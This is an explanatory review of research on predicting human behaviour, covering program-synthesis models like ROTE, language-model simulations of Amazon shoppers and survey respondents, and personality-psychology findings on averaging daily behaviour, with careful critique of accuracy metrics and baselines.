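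Their method, ROTE, gives a large language model about 20 steps of someone's behaviour and has it write 30 Python programs that might have produced them. One program might have the person walk left to a wall, then right to a wall, and repeat. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs against one another, as Ramachandran and Amir did with reward functions.

A program's prior is the probability that the language model gave its text. Every additional word lowers this probability, so short programs tend to have an advantage. Because people's behavior isn't deterministic, as the programs are meant to be, ROTE allows for noise. It gives the action that a program selects a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions.

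Suppose a figure has walked along a wall for 19 steps, and two programs have predicted every step. At the corner, one program predicts a right turn and the other predicts that the figure will turn back. The figure turns right. With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, the first program gave this step a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.02, so the odds shift toward the first by a factor of 45. If a program gets none of the observed steps right, ROTE has the language model write a replacement. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs from the current state and adds up their weighted predictions. For later actions it keeps running them, which takes far less computing than prompting a language model at every step.

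Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a 10-by-10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten routines. Seven followed simple rules, such as patrolling the outer wall clockwise or moving in an L shape. The other three involved searching for an efficient path, for example to carry a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out their own interpretation of each routine for 30 steps, without seeing the code.

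Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. They had first seen three other recordings of the same actor that the programs were not given. ROTE predicted ten steps, as did the programs it was compared with: an imitation model, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, the goal-inference program from Zhang and colleagues.

The researchers also had ROTE predict the hand-written routines themselves and the actions of simulated household robots run by language models, which chose among 19 tools. The table gives each method's best result and the accuracy of a random guess.

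| Method | People acting out routines, next ten actions | Hand-written routines, next ten actions | Household robots, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 32.9% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Language model asked directly | 17.6% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| AutoToM | 15.6% | 20.2% | 5.0% |
| Random guess | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% |

Jha and colleagues published a chart and significance tests, but not exact percentages, for the imitation model and the human predictors. ROTE predicted people's actions significantly better than the imitation model did, both for the next action (p < 0.05) and over several steps (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's accuracy at predicting people's next action as human-level.

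### Routines performed on request

The people in the recordings had been asked to perform routines, so programs for routines unsurprisingly described them well. The experiment shows that a language model can often recover a script from 20 steps when someone is following one, but it can't show how much of ordinary behaviour is scripted, because none of the participants were pursuing their own aims.

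It is also a weak test of goal models. AutoToM was no better than chance at predicting people or household robots, and with two of the three language models Jha and colleagues tried, it scored 0% everywhere. That is well below chance, which suggests that the program wasn't working properly in this setting. Zhang and colleagues had run it on GPT-4o, which is much more capable than the small models used here, and had tested it on stories. A fairer test would have used an inverse planner built for grids, such as the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for keys and gems. The imitation model was also at a disadvantage, because it had apparently trained on recordings of the hand-written routines, not of people.

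ROTE reached human-level accuracy on average, but its accuracy on individual tasks was quite different from people's. ROTE was more accurate on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were much better at predicting goal-directed behavior, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They were also better at predicting the clockwise patrol, which is just as repetitive as the other routines, so the distinction between routines and goals doesn't fully explain the difference. Jha and colleagues suggest that more powerful language models may be needed to close the gap.

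A program that predicts fairly well may still misdescribe what the person is doing. One program ROTE produced for the grid has the agent pick up any block it is standing on and otherwise move in a random free direction. In another case, the language model described a patrolling figure as exploring at random. Jha and colleagues note that their method predicts only actions and that nobody has yet checked whether the programs match the way people understand one another.

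ROTE's best result came from a test that usually favours goal models. Jha and colleagues gave it observations of a figure following one of the hand-written routines in one grid, then moved the figure to a grid with a different layout. ROTE kept the same programs and predicted the figure's actions better than any of its rivals. A script can therefore still work when circumstances change if it is written in general terms, such as "follow the wall", rather than as a fixed route to the café, such as "two blocks north, then east".

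A program can also contain a goal. The routine that carries a green block to a corner searches for the shortest path, so it is an agent model by any reasonable definition. The researchers varied how strictly the language model had to stick to a fixed list of states and rules for switching between them. For the hand-written routines, strictness made little difference (45.7% against 47.9% with the loosest instructions). For people, the differences were within the margin of error. For the household robots, which had to find objects they couldn't see and adapt to what they found, strictness lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 44.0%. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better.

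### When to expect a script

A goal model works better when a situation is new and one action is clearly better than the others, as with the driver who has to brake or crash. It needs no examples, only a roughly correct idea of what people want. When several actions are about equally good, knowing the goal doesn't help predict which one a person will choose, and a record of what that person did last time is more useful. A script or a distribution over policies can use a record of 20 steps or a few minutes.

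An imitation model needs many more examples, and they must come from much the same situation, but it makes no assumption about why people act as they do. Its quality can vary a lot even within one game. Carroll and colleagues' imitation models played about as well as an average person in three kitchens and much worse in the other two. In those two, the program trained with them had no clear advantage when playing with real people.

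People's behaviour may also become more script-like over time. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) studied pairs of people who had to coordinate their actions. Two trained annotators wrote programs to describe how ten of the pairs behaved, and a language model did the same after seeing the annotators' programs for other pairs. The annotators' programs scored 0.35 for reproducing the recorded actions in the first block of the experiment and 0.56 in the second, while the language model's scored 0.36 and 0.61. Since both improved by a similar amount, the behaviour had probably become more regular as the pairs got used to working together. For two people who cook together, a goal model might therefore be the better choice at first and a script after a month.

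Programs can also describe consistent mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) does this for ARC, a set of puzzles in which people infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. From people's wrong answers, an automated method produced 8,246 different valid programs, each a rule that someone might have followed. A wrong answer can come from following the wrong rule perfectly, but the Boltzmann rule would treat it as noise. However, these programs explain answers that people had already given, and many rules can lead to the same wrong grid.

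The difficulty of recovering the right program is clearest when the player actually is a program. In *RevengeBench*, a benchmark from 2026, language models watch a hidden program play games and try to reconstruct its code. They can also design opponents to draw out moves that reveal how it works. Across twelve leading models, the reconstructions closed between 34% and 72% of the initial distance between the reconstructed program's actions and the hidden program's.

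## Online shoppers: predicting the next click and the purchase

The Overcooked players had six possible actions at every step. A shopper on Amazon can click any link on the page, type any search phrase or close the window, so a prediction can be wrong in many more ways. It is also easy to check whether a shopper bought something or left without buying, so researchers can score the same model on both single clicks and the outcome of the session.

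*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with records from 3,526 Amazon customers who agreed to share them. The records cover 31,865 sessions and 230,965 actions. Every session starts with a search and ends when the customer buys something (4,432 sessions) or leaves (27,433).

At each step after the first search, a language model received a simplified version of the page's code, the earlier pages and actions, and a reason for each earlier action. Nobody had asked the shoppers for their reasons, so another language model had made up plausible ones. The first model then wrote a reason for the next action, and then the action.

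These models have no explicit reward function or planner. When researchers only give them instructions (prompting), the models rely on what they learned about shoppers from their training text. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned some small models, training them further on the recorded sessions. These fine-tuned models are much like the imitation models of the cooking game, except that they generate a reason before each action.

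A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly. If Ana searches for a desk lamp and clicks the third lamp on the list, a model that predicted the second lamp scores nothing for that step. If she then types "small desk lamp", a prediction of "desk lamp small" is also wrong. Lu and colleagues calculated the share of correct predictions in each session and averaged over sessions, so that long sessions wouldn't count more than short ones.

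| Model | Exact next action | F1 score for purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and made-up reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

### What an F1 score of 20% means

Every model in the table has a higher number for purchases than for next actions, which looks like support for the first claim. But an F1 score is not an accuracy. It combines two shares. Precision is the share of predicted purchases that really happened, and recall is the share of real purchases that the model predicted:

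F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This formula leaves out correctly predicted departures, which matters because only 13.9% of the sessions ended in a purchase. Predicting a departure every time would be correct for 86.1% of sessions but give an F1 score of 0.

Suppose 139 of 1,000 sessions end in a purchase, and a model predicts 139 purchases, 47 of them correctly. Its precision, recall and F1 score are all 34%, and the best Qwen model's F1 score is about the same. Yet this hypothetical model classifies 816 of the 1,000 sessions correctly, an accuracy of 82%. Comparing an F1 score of 34% with a next-action accuracy of 17% therefore makes no sense.

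The rarity of purchases also lowers the F1 score. A model that identifies half of all purchases and misclassifies a tenth of all departures as purchases would have an F1 score of 47% if 13.9% of sessions end in a purchase, and 63% if 55.6% do. Its ability to distinguish purchases from departures is the same in both cases.

A fairer test is to compare each score with the score from guessing without any knowledge of the shopper. If the test sessions had the same share of purchases as the whole dataset, predicting a purchase every time would give an F1 score of 24.4%, and tossing a coin would give 21.8%. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the prompted models, scored 20.0%. The best fine-tuned models scored about 34%, a modest improvement over guessing.

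The models therefore predicted the broad outcome poorly too. They did no better on next actions by the same kind of comparison. An average session has about seven actions, and the study tests all but the first. A rule that always predicted departure would be right once in each session that ended without a purchase. Its accuracy would average roughly 14%, more than DeepSeek-R1's 11.9%, and would be higher if many sessions were short.

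### Knowing what someone wants but not when they will give up

Each session began with a search that showed the shopper's immediate goal, but the prompted models mispredicted how people pursue such a goal. The models bought too often, used filters too much and tended to stay with the first search phrase. People searched 2.82 times per session on average and used filters less than a seventh as often as they searched.

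In one session, a shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected it to "tee connector". The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the correction, while Claude predicted a click on a product. Lu and colleagues suggest that language models act like shoppers who always finish because developers train and test them on finishing tasks. The self-play programs in the cooking game likewise overestimated how efficiently people would play.

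This is a counterexample to the second claim. General knowledge about shoppers, even in a large model, helped prediction less than records of what shoppers had done. Fine-tuning raised the small Qwen model's next-action accuracy from 4% to 17%. The made-up reasons mattered less. They improved the purchase scores of all six models that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned but lowered next-action accuracy for two.

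The purchase test is also narrower than a test of a "broad outcome." The model saw everything up to the last step and had to predict only that step. Its instructions were the same as before, so it wasn't told that the session was about to end. Predicting whether Ana's next click will be the "buy" button is therefore another next-action test, with a less detailed answer. Testing foresight would require the model to predict at her first search whether she will buy a lamp.

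### The right kind of click on the wrong thing

Finding out how much of the failure comes from demanding the exact product or phrase requires sorting the errors. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *OPeRA* with a public dataset that also records who the shoppers were and, sometimes, why they acted. They recruited 84 frequent Amazon customers who were planning to buy something, and 51 of them contributed sessions. For four weeks, a browser extension recorded what the shoppers saw and did, and occasionally prompted them to explain the action they had just taken.

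The participants also filled in a survey about their age, income, shopping habits and personality, and had the option of giving a 20-minute interview. The cleaned dataset contains 527 sessions, 5,856 actions and 207 stated reasons. It leaves out scrolling, which made up two thirds of the original actions. *Customer-Agent* (2026) uses OPeRA as a baseline but argues that the dataset's shoppers have similar incomes and shopping habits, which limits the variety of their behaviour.

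Wang and colleagues tested four prompted models on 902 actions from 90 sessions. The best, GPT-4.1, predicted 21.5% of the actions exactly when it had the shopper's profile. Its predictions divide up as follows:

| GPT-4.1's prediction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 194 | 21.5% |
| A click, but on the wrong thing | 548 | 60.8% |
| Typed text, but the wrong words | 26 | 2.9% |
| The wrong type of action | 134 | 14.9% |

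GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the type of action (clicking, typing or leaving) 85% of the time. Always predicting a click would have been slightly more accurate, because 87% of the actions were clicks.

The 548 wrong clicks are hard to interpret because they mix near misses with complete misunderstandings. Predicting the wrong lamp is a small error if the shopper was comparing lamps, but predicting a click on a lamp when the shopper went to read reviews is a larger one. The dataset distinguishes 13 kinds of click, such as clicks on reviews, product links, filters and purchase buttons, and a later study used these categories to separate the two sorts of error.

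### Customer-R1 and its four measures

That study is *Customer-R1*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on OPeRA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OPeRA's sessions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes predictions and receives a reward for each exactly correct one. Rewards ranged from 1 for correctly predicting that the shopper would leave to 2,000 for a correct search phrase, to stop the model from concentrating on easy actions.

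They scored the result in four ways:

- Exact action is the share of predictions that match in every detail, including the item clicked or the words typed.
- Type of action distinguishes only clicks, typed text and departures. It is the average of the F1 scores for the three types, so the rare departures count as much as the common clicks.
- Kind of action is the share of predictions with the right kind of click, or correctly identified as typed text or a departure, whatever the item or words.
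- Session outcome is an average of the F1 scores for purchases and departures, weighted by how often each occurs.

| Model | Exact action | Type of action | Kind of action | Session outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 7.3% | 33.4% | 25.7% | 41.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.7% | 31.2% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Both kinds of training | 39.6% | 78.5% | 61.2% | 79.5% |
| Both, without the profile | 37.8% | 66.7% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
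| Both, with profiles shuffled between shoppers | 28.9% | 38.9% | 40.4% | 48.4% |

The first and third columns show how many of the errors come from requiring an exact match. The best model missed the exact action 60.4% of the time. In 21.6% of all cases it predicted the right kind of action but the wrong item or words, and in 38.8% it predicted the wrong kind. Requiring an exact match therefore accounts for a little over a third of its errors and about a fifth of the prompted model's, so most errors would remain if the scoring counted only the kind of action.

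Some exact actions may also be impossible to predict. Lu and colleagues point out that people make typing errors and half-random clicks that the same person might not repeat. They add that their models receive the page's code while shoppers see pictures, so the models can't detect that one lamp looks nicer.

Purchases are common in OPeRA, partly because the researchers recruited people who planned to buy something. They also counted clicks on checkout, "buy now" and subscription buttons as purchases, since they didn't record payments. By this count, 50 of the 90 test sessions ended in a purchase, so always predicting one would give a weighted score of 39.7% on session outcomes. The prompted model and the model trained only with reinforcement learning scored barely higher, and the latter never predicted that a shopper would leave.

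The model with both kinds of training did far better, at 79.5%. This fits the first claim, because the model missed most exact actions but was usually right about whether the shopper would buy. But it learned to predict this from other sessions, and it has no planner. An imitation model can show the same pattern as an agent model when there are only two possible outcomes but dozens of possible next actions.

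### What it helps to know about the shopper

A profile contains what an agent model would treat as lasting preferences, for instance that Ana watches prices and distrusts advertisements. It should therefore help more in predicting whether she buys than what she clicks next. The results for the fully trained Customer-R1 fit this expectation, as the profile raised its accuracy on exact actions by 1.8 percentage points and its outcome score by 19.7 points.

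There were only 90 test sessions, so each one changes the outcome score by about one percentage point, and the size of the second gain is uncertain. For the model that had only been fine-tuned, Wang and colleagues report an outcome score with the profile of 66.3% in one table and 75.9% in another. It scored 61.0% without the profile, so the profile added either about 5 points or about 15. The profile made almost no difference to the model's accuracy on exact actions.

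Shuffling the profiles hurt performance more than removing them. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had adapted to individual shoppers, but it may have done so without using the profiles as descriptions of what people want. The test sessions came from 15 of the dataset's shoppers. If the model trained on other sessions by the same people, it could use a profile to recognize a shopper and reproduce that person's habits. Testing the model on people absent from the training data would settle this.

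For prompted models, the profiles were much less useful. In the original OPeRA tests, adding a profile didn't raise any of the four models' accuracy on exact actions. It improved all four models' predictions of the kind of click by 1 to 4.5 points. Predictions of session outcomes got slightly better for two models and worse for the other two, with GPT-4.1 falling from 58.5% to 47.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a long profile in the prompt may distract a model from the current page.

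The shoppers' stated reasons had mixed effects too. Without the profiles, giving the models the shoppers' earlier reasons changed each model's accuracy on exact actions by less than one point. It raised GPT-4.1's outcome score from 51.2% to 58.5% but made little difference to the other three models' scores. The shoppers gave reasons for only about one action in 28, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model could do if it always knew what the shopper was thinking.

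In Customer-R1, every training action came with a reason, usually one written by a language model. Without profiles, adding these reasons raised accuracy on exact next actions from 34.2% to 37.8% but lowered the score for predicting the session's outcome from 67.4% to 59.7%.

### Newer models

Most of the language models in these studies date from 2024 and early 2025. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 90 OPeRA sessions. Without a profile of the shopper, Opus 4.6 predicted 19.1% of actions exactly, compared with 9.1% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same test. With the shopper's real profile, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, at 17.1%.

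Chen and colleagues then replaced the real profile with one that Claude had inferred from the shopper's behaviour. For each action, Claude listed the alternatives visible on the page and proposed beliefs that would explain the choice. It combined these into seven competing descriptions of the person, and the best-rated one served as the profile. The method resembles AutoToM's version of inverse planning. With the inferred profile, accuracy rose to 25.7%.

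The inferred profiles described particular shopping decisions, which may explain the gain better than any insight into character. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this format suits the task. They also describe holding back sessions for a different test but don't describe doing so for this one, so the profiles may have contained information about the actions Claude was asked to predict.

Claude predicted the session's outcome correctly 64% to 69% of the time, depending on the profile. Always predicting a purchase would have been right 56% of the time if purchases were as common as in the original test. So the newer model did only moderately better than a fixed guess on the outcome as well.

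In the test with held-back sessions, Claude used the inferred profiles to predict what categories of goods 27 shoppers would look for next. Its three best guesses included a correct category for every shopper. Guessing the most popular categories gave a correct one for 89% of them. Broad interests were easy to predict here, mostly because many people share them.

*ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures so far. Its system is much closer to an agent model than the others. It keeps a written record of what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do, and updates the record when the page reveals something important. At each step, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) proposes four actions and simulates what would follow from each over two steps. It then rates how well each simulated path fits the shopper's profile, beliefs and intentions. If two actions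 rate almost equally, a smaller model trained on real sessions picks the one a real shopper would be more likely to take.

ShopMind predicted 41.2% of actions exactly on OPeRA and 31.3% on the Amazon data of Lu and colleagues. Its top three predictions included the correct action 60.9% of the time on OPeRA and 45.9% on the Amazon data. An explicit model of beliefs and intentions can therefore be competitive with imitation at predicting single clicks, at least with help from an imitation model.

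Hou and colleagues also tested their system on sessions from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, removing one part at a time. Accuracy on exact actions fell from 53.6% to 44.7% without the component trained on real behaviour, and to 13.3% without the record of beliefs and intentions. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the second claim, because assumptions about how shoppers think contributed far more to accuracy than observed choices did. But the result is surprising, given how poorly prompted models have done elsewhere, and it comes from a single study by the system's developers.

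The comparison between ShopMind and Customer-R1 is another reason for caution. Customer-R1 predicted 27.8% of OPeRA's actions in this comparison, but 39.6% in its original study. Its F1 score for purchases was 0 on both OPeRA and the Amazon data. On the Amazon data, it scored 94.9% for departures, but a rule that always predicted departure would score about 93%. Even with this bias toward predicting departure, Customer-R1 matched 28.0% of the Amazon actions, only three points fewer than ShopMind.

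ShopMind was more accurate on single actions, but it was not the best at predicting purchases. On OPeRA its F1 score for purchases was 54.2%, while a plain prompted model reached 67.3%, probably because a bias towards buying raises the score when most sessions end in a purchase. On the Amazon data ShopMind scored 58.5% for purchases but only 27.5% for departures, which were far more common.

Hou and colleagues also had ShopMind simulate entire sessions, given only the shopper's profile, the shopping task and the first page. On the Amazon data, the share of simulated sessions that ended in a purchase was within about 0.2 percentage points of the real share. A model can get this share right and still be wrong about most of the individual buyers, because wrongly predicted purchases offset missed ones.

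## Survey and laboratory participants: single choices and averages over many

Errors in predicting a person's individual days can cancel out in an average, just as errors about individual shoppers can cancel out in a total. It may be impossible to predict how talkative Ana will be on Tuesday, but her average over a month is much easier to predict. A model could therefore predict long stretches of behaviour well and single acts badly simply because averaging cancels errors, whether or not the model includes a goal.

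### Mischel's correlations and Epstein's diaries

For much of the twentieth century, personality psychologists expected people to keep their rank from one situation to the next. A child who was more conscientious than another in class should also be more conscientious at home. Hartshorne and May tested this on schoolchildren in the 1920s and found less consistency than expected. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the research since then and found that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between personality tests and behaviour, rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel later said that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

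Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 with studies in which people kept daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but the correlation between people's averages for odd-numbered and even-numbered days rose as Epstein included more days. He could accept Mischel's low figures for single acts and still argue that dispositions predict how people behave on average.

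### Fourteen days, and the day after

Suppose each day's behaviour is the sum of a stable part, which differs between people, and a passing part due to mood, circumstances and luck. The correlation r between two single days is then the stable part's share of the total variance. In an average over n days, the stable part stays the same size while the variance of the passing part shrinks to 1/n. The correlation between two such averages is

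r(n) = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, is used to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. It also applies to averages over more days. If two single days correlate at 0.2, two 14-day averages correlate at 14 × 0.2 / (1 + 13 × 0.2) = 2.8 / 3.6, or about 0.78.

Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an average over n days and one further day is √(r × r(n)), which grows much more slowly than r(n) as n increases.

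| Days in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column can't rise above √0.2, or about 0.45, however long the record is. Two weeks of diaries therefore predict the next two weeks rather well but tomorrow rather badly. This is the pattern in the first claim about agent models, yet the calculation that produces it here includes no goals, beliefs or planner. The limit of 0.45 also means that Mischel's correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are compatible with quite stable dispositions.

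Studies of daily life show the same contrast. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 31% of the variation in neurotic behaviour and 55% of the variation in open behaviour, and the rest was variation within the same person. Differences between people accounted for more of the variation in feelings and other experiences, at 54% to 67%. People's weekly averages for neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next.

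*How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people repeatedly rated their behaviour over the previous half hour. A typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits, so the same person could be very outgoing at one moment and withdrawn at another. Trait questionnaires still predicted people's overall levels. They were also good predictors of behaviour at randomly chosen moments, so the value of 0.2 in the example should not be assumed to hold generally.

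### What the average leaves out

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the days are comparable, that the stable part doesn't drift and that the passing influences are independent. A week of flu violates the last assumption, because one cause affects seven days. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant error, so if Ana always overstates in her diary how much she talks, the average of 14 entries will overstate it too.

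A stable average needn't reflect a trait or a goal. Suppose Ana talks to 40 people a day, month after month, because she works at a reception desk. Her average is easy to predict but is almost no evidence of whether she likes company. If her employer moves her to the archive, the average drops sharply. Critics raised this objection to the studies of averages, which hadn't controlled for the situations people were usually in. Mischel could accept much of the evidence. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, he wrote in 1979 that behaviour seemed substantially stable over time but only slightly consistent across situations.

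An average can also obscure a regular pattern of behavior. Someone who is always chatty with friends and always silent in meetings has a middling average talkativeness that matches their behavior in neither setting. A forecaster who knows which setting is coming can predict how much this person will talk in the next hour better than the average can, contrary to what the first claim would suggest.

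A correlation describes a group as a whole. Asendorpf (1992) points out in *Beyond stability* that even a correlation of around 0.70 over five years leaves room for some people to change a great deal.

So a stable average is more like the coin that lands heads about 500 times in 1,000 than the driver who gets to the airport despite a closed road. To attribute a goal to Ana, an observer would need to see her adjust her actions when something gets in the way.

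### A two-hour interview and 1,052 imitations

Researchers have recently tried to predict single answers instead, by having language models impersonate particular people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt, and was revised in 2026 with a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these measures.

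The researchers gave the language model each person's interview transcript, or other information such as age and income, and instructed it to imitate that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict.

People don't always give the same answer twice, and the second round shows how often participants repeated their own answers. The study's earlier version became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure means the simulated people's accuracy was 85% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers, not that the simulated people gave the right answer 85% of the time. The table divides the revised results in the same way and adds the average error in the games, where each choice lies on a scale from 0 to 1.

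| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

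Giving the most popular answer to every question would score 75% on the relative measure without any information about individuals. Adding demographics improved accuracy by about one point. The interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between the popular answer's score and the person's own consistency, so information about individuals mattered a lot here.

A forecaster can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If every question had two possible answers and a person gave the likelier one 88% of the time, they would agree with themselves two weeks later only 79% of the time, because they would sometimes give the less likely answer in either round. A forecaster who always picked the likelier answer would be right 88% of the time.

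Much of what the model needed was common sense. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. This only partly fits the second claim, because the model's general knowledge was of little use without specific information to apply it to. It needed little of that information, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

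None of this requires the model to work out what a person wants. A set of decision trees, an ordinary statistical method that doesn't process language, matched 72.6% of the answers using demographics and other survey responses. It had the advantage of training on other participants' answers to the same questions. A much smaller language model with that kind of training reached 75.2%.

### Generous in the interview

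The games are the nearest thing in the study to watching people act. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to someone else. The interviews didn't help predict these choices. The prompted model's average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, depending on what it knew about the person, which is about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice. People's own second choices had an error of 0.21, so some improvement was possible. The simulated players were also too rational. Their choices were closer than real people's to whatever would earn the most money, and the two-hour interviews made no measurable difference to this.

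Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal a person's values but not how the person acts on them when money or reputation is at stake. If they are right, this is good evidence for the first claim, and the missing part is the planner. But a fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so tailoring predictions to individuals may add little accuracy in these games.

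Results for personality look better. Simulated and real trait scores correlated at 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test. Each score averages several answers, which removes some of the noise. The model given only demographics still reached 0.73, but its average error was no smaller than if it had assigned everyone the average score, so it distinguished people poorly despite the high correlation.

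### Correlated across questions or across people

The answer depends on whether one correlates across questions or across people. Suppose almost everyone rates honesty above punctuality and punctuality above fame. A model that predicts the same three ratings for everyone will correlate highly with each person's ratings across the questions, but its predictions can't distinguish people who gave higher ratings on a single question from those who gave lower ones.

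Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* when they compare their results with those of Park's team. They calculated correlations across people, whereas Park's team had calculated them across questions. Each of their "digital twins" was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, economic preferences and mental abilities. The answers came from a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had collected from over 2,000 people and described in *Twin-2K-500*. In a first test on questions from that dataset, the twins had matched people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own when asked again.

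For the harder test, 23 researchers designed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. They invited the original participants back and gave the twins the same questions. To calculate accuracy, they divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person's answer is 5 and the twin's is 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, accuracy is 0.83.

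| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is about what someone would score by always choosing the midpoint of a scale if people's answers were spread evenly along it (0.75). Using 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than using 14 demographic facts. It did raise the correlation to about 0.2, so the twins captured something about how people differ. A correlation of 0.2 between single days was enough for Epstein's method to work, so one might hope that averaging would improve the twins' predictions too.

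Averaging over people didn't cancel the twins' errors in Peng and colleagues' study. The twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers estimated that the twins' mean was about as informative as asking ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Broad outcomes are easier to predict than single ones only if the errors are mostly independent.

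The 2026 results of Park and colleagues are more favourable to simulated individuals. They compared simulations of 200 participants with a generic one that knew nothing about the person. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the generic answers 75% of the time and with the person they simulated 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A newer model and different questions may each explain some of the difference from the twin studies. General Social Survey items ask about lasting attitudes, while many of the 164 outcomes were reactions to something new. *Identity from the Outside* counts the interview study as the strongest evidence that a model can resemble a particular person, but calls it narrow because it covers questionnaires and short tasks and doesn't follow anyone over time.

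### Fifty units when nobody orders fifty

A model can also match a group's average while getting every person in the group wrong. If half the managers in an experiment order 40 units of stock and half order 60, a model that always orders 50 matches the average exactly. The Wasserstein distance would show this error because it measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here, that distance is 10 units.

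Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a milder version of this in nine well-known experiments on operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, supply chains and queues. In one experiment, people decide how much to order before they know the demand, and they typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. The researchers gave several language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the same instructions and rounds as the human participants and tested the same hypotheses on both.

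The models reproduced most of the effects, often with the same direction and statistical significance. But their choices usually had the wrong spread and missed the extremes and separate clusters found in human choices. Asking the models to reason step by step improved the match in some experiments and worsened it in others. Adjusting the randomness of their word choice improved the match more reliably, but this can make the answers more varied as a group without making any single answer a better prediction of what a particular manager would choose.

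Park and colleagues also found that simulated answers varied too little. Their standard deviation was 70% of the real one with demographics only, and 87% with interviews and surveys. The simulations distorted the sizes of experimental effects more, typically exaggerating them by a factor of 8.2 with demographics only and 4.9 with interviews and surveys. Even so, the five experiments' effects ranked in much the same order as they did in people, with a correlation of 0.92. A researcher who relied on the simulations would know which effect was largest but would recruit far too few participants to detect it.

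### Centaur and the next choice in an experiment

The model Centaur is the clearest challenge to the idea that single choices are the hard part to predict. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a large collection of psychological experiments written out as text, with each participant's choices in order. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and what the participant has done so far. It has no explicit reward function or planner, yet it predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists had built for particular tasks and which often include values and a choice rule.

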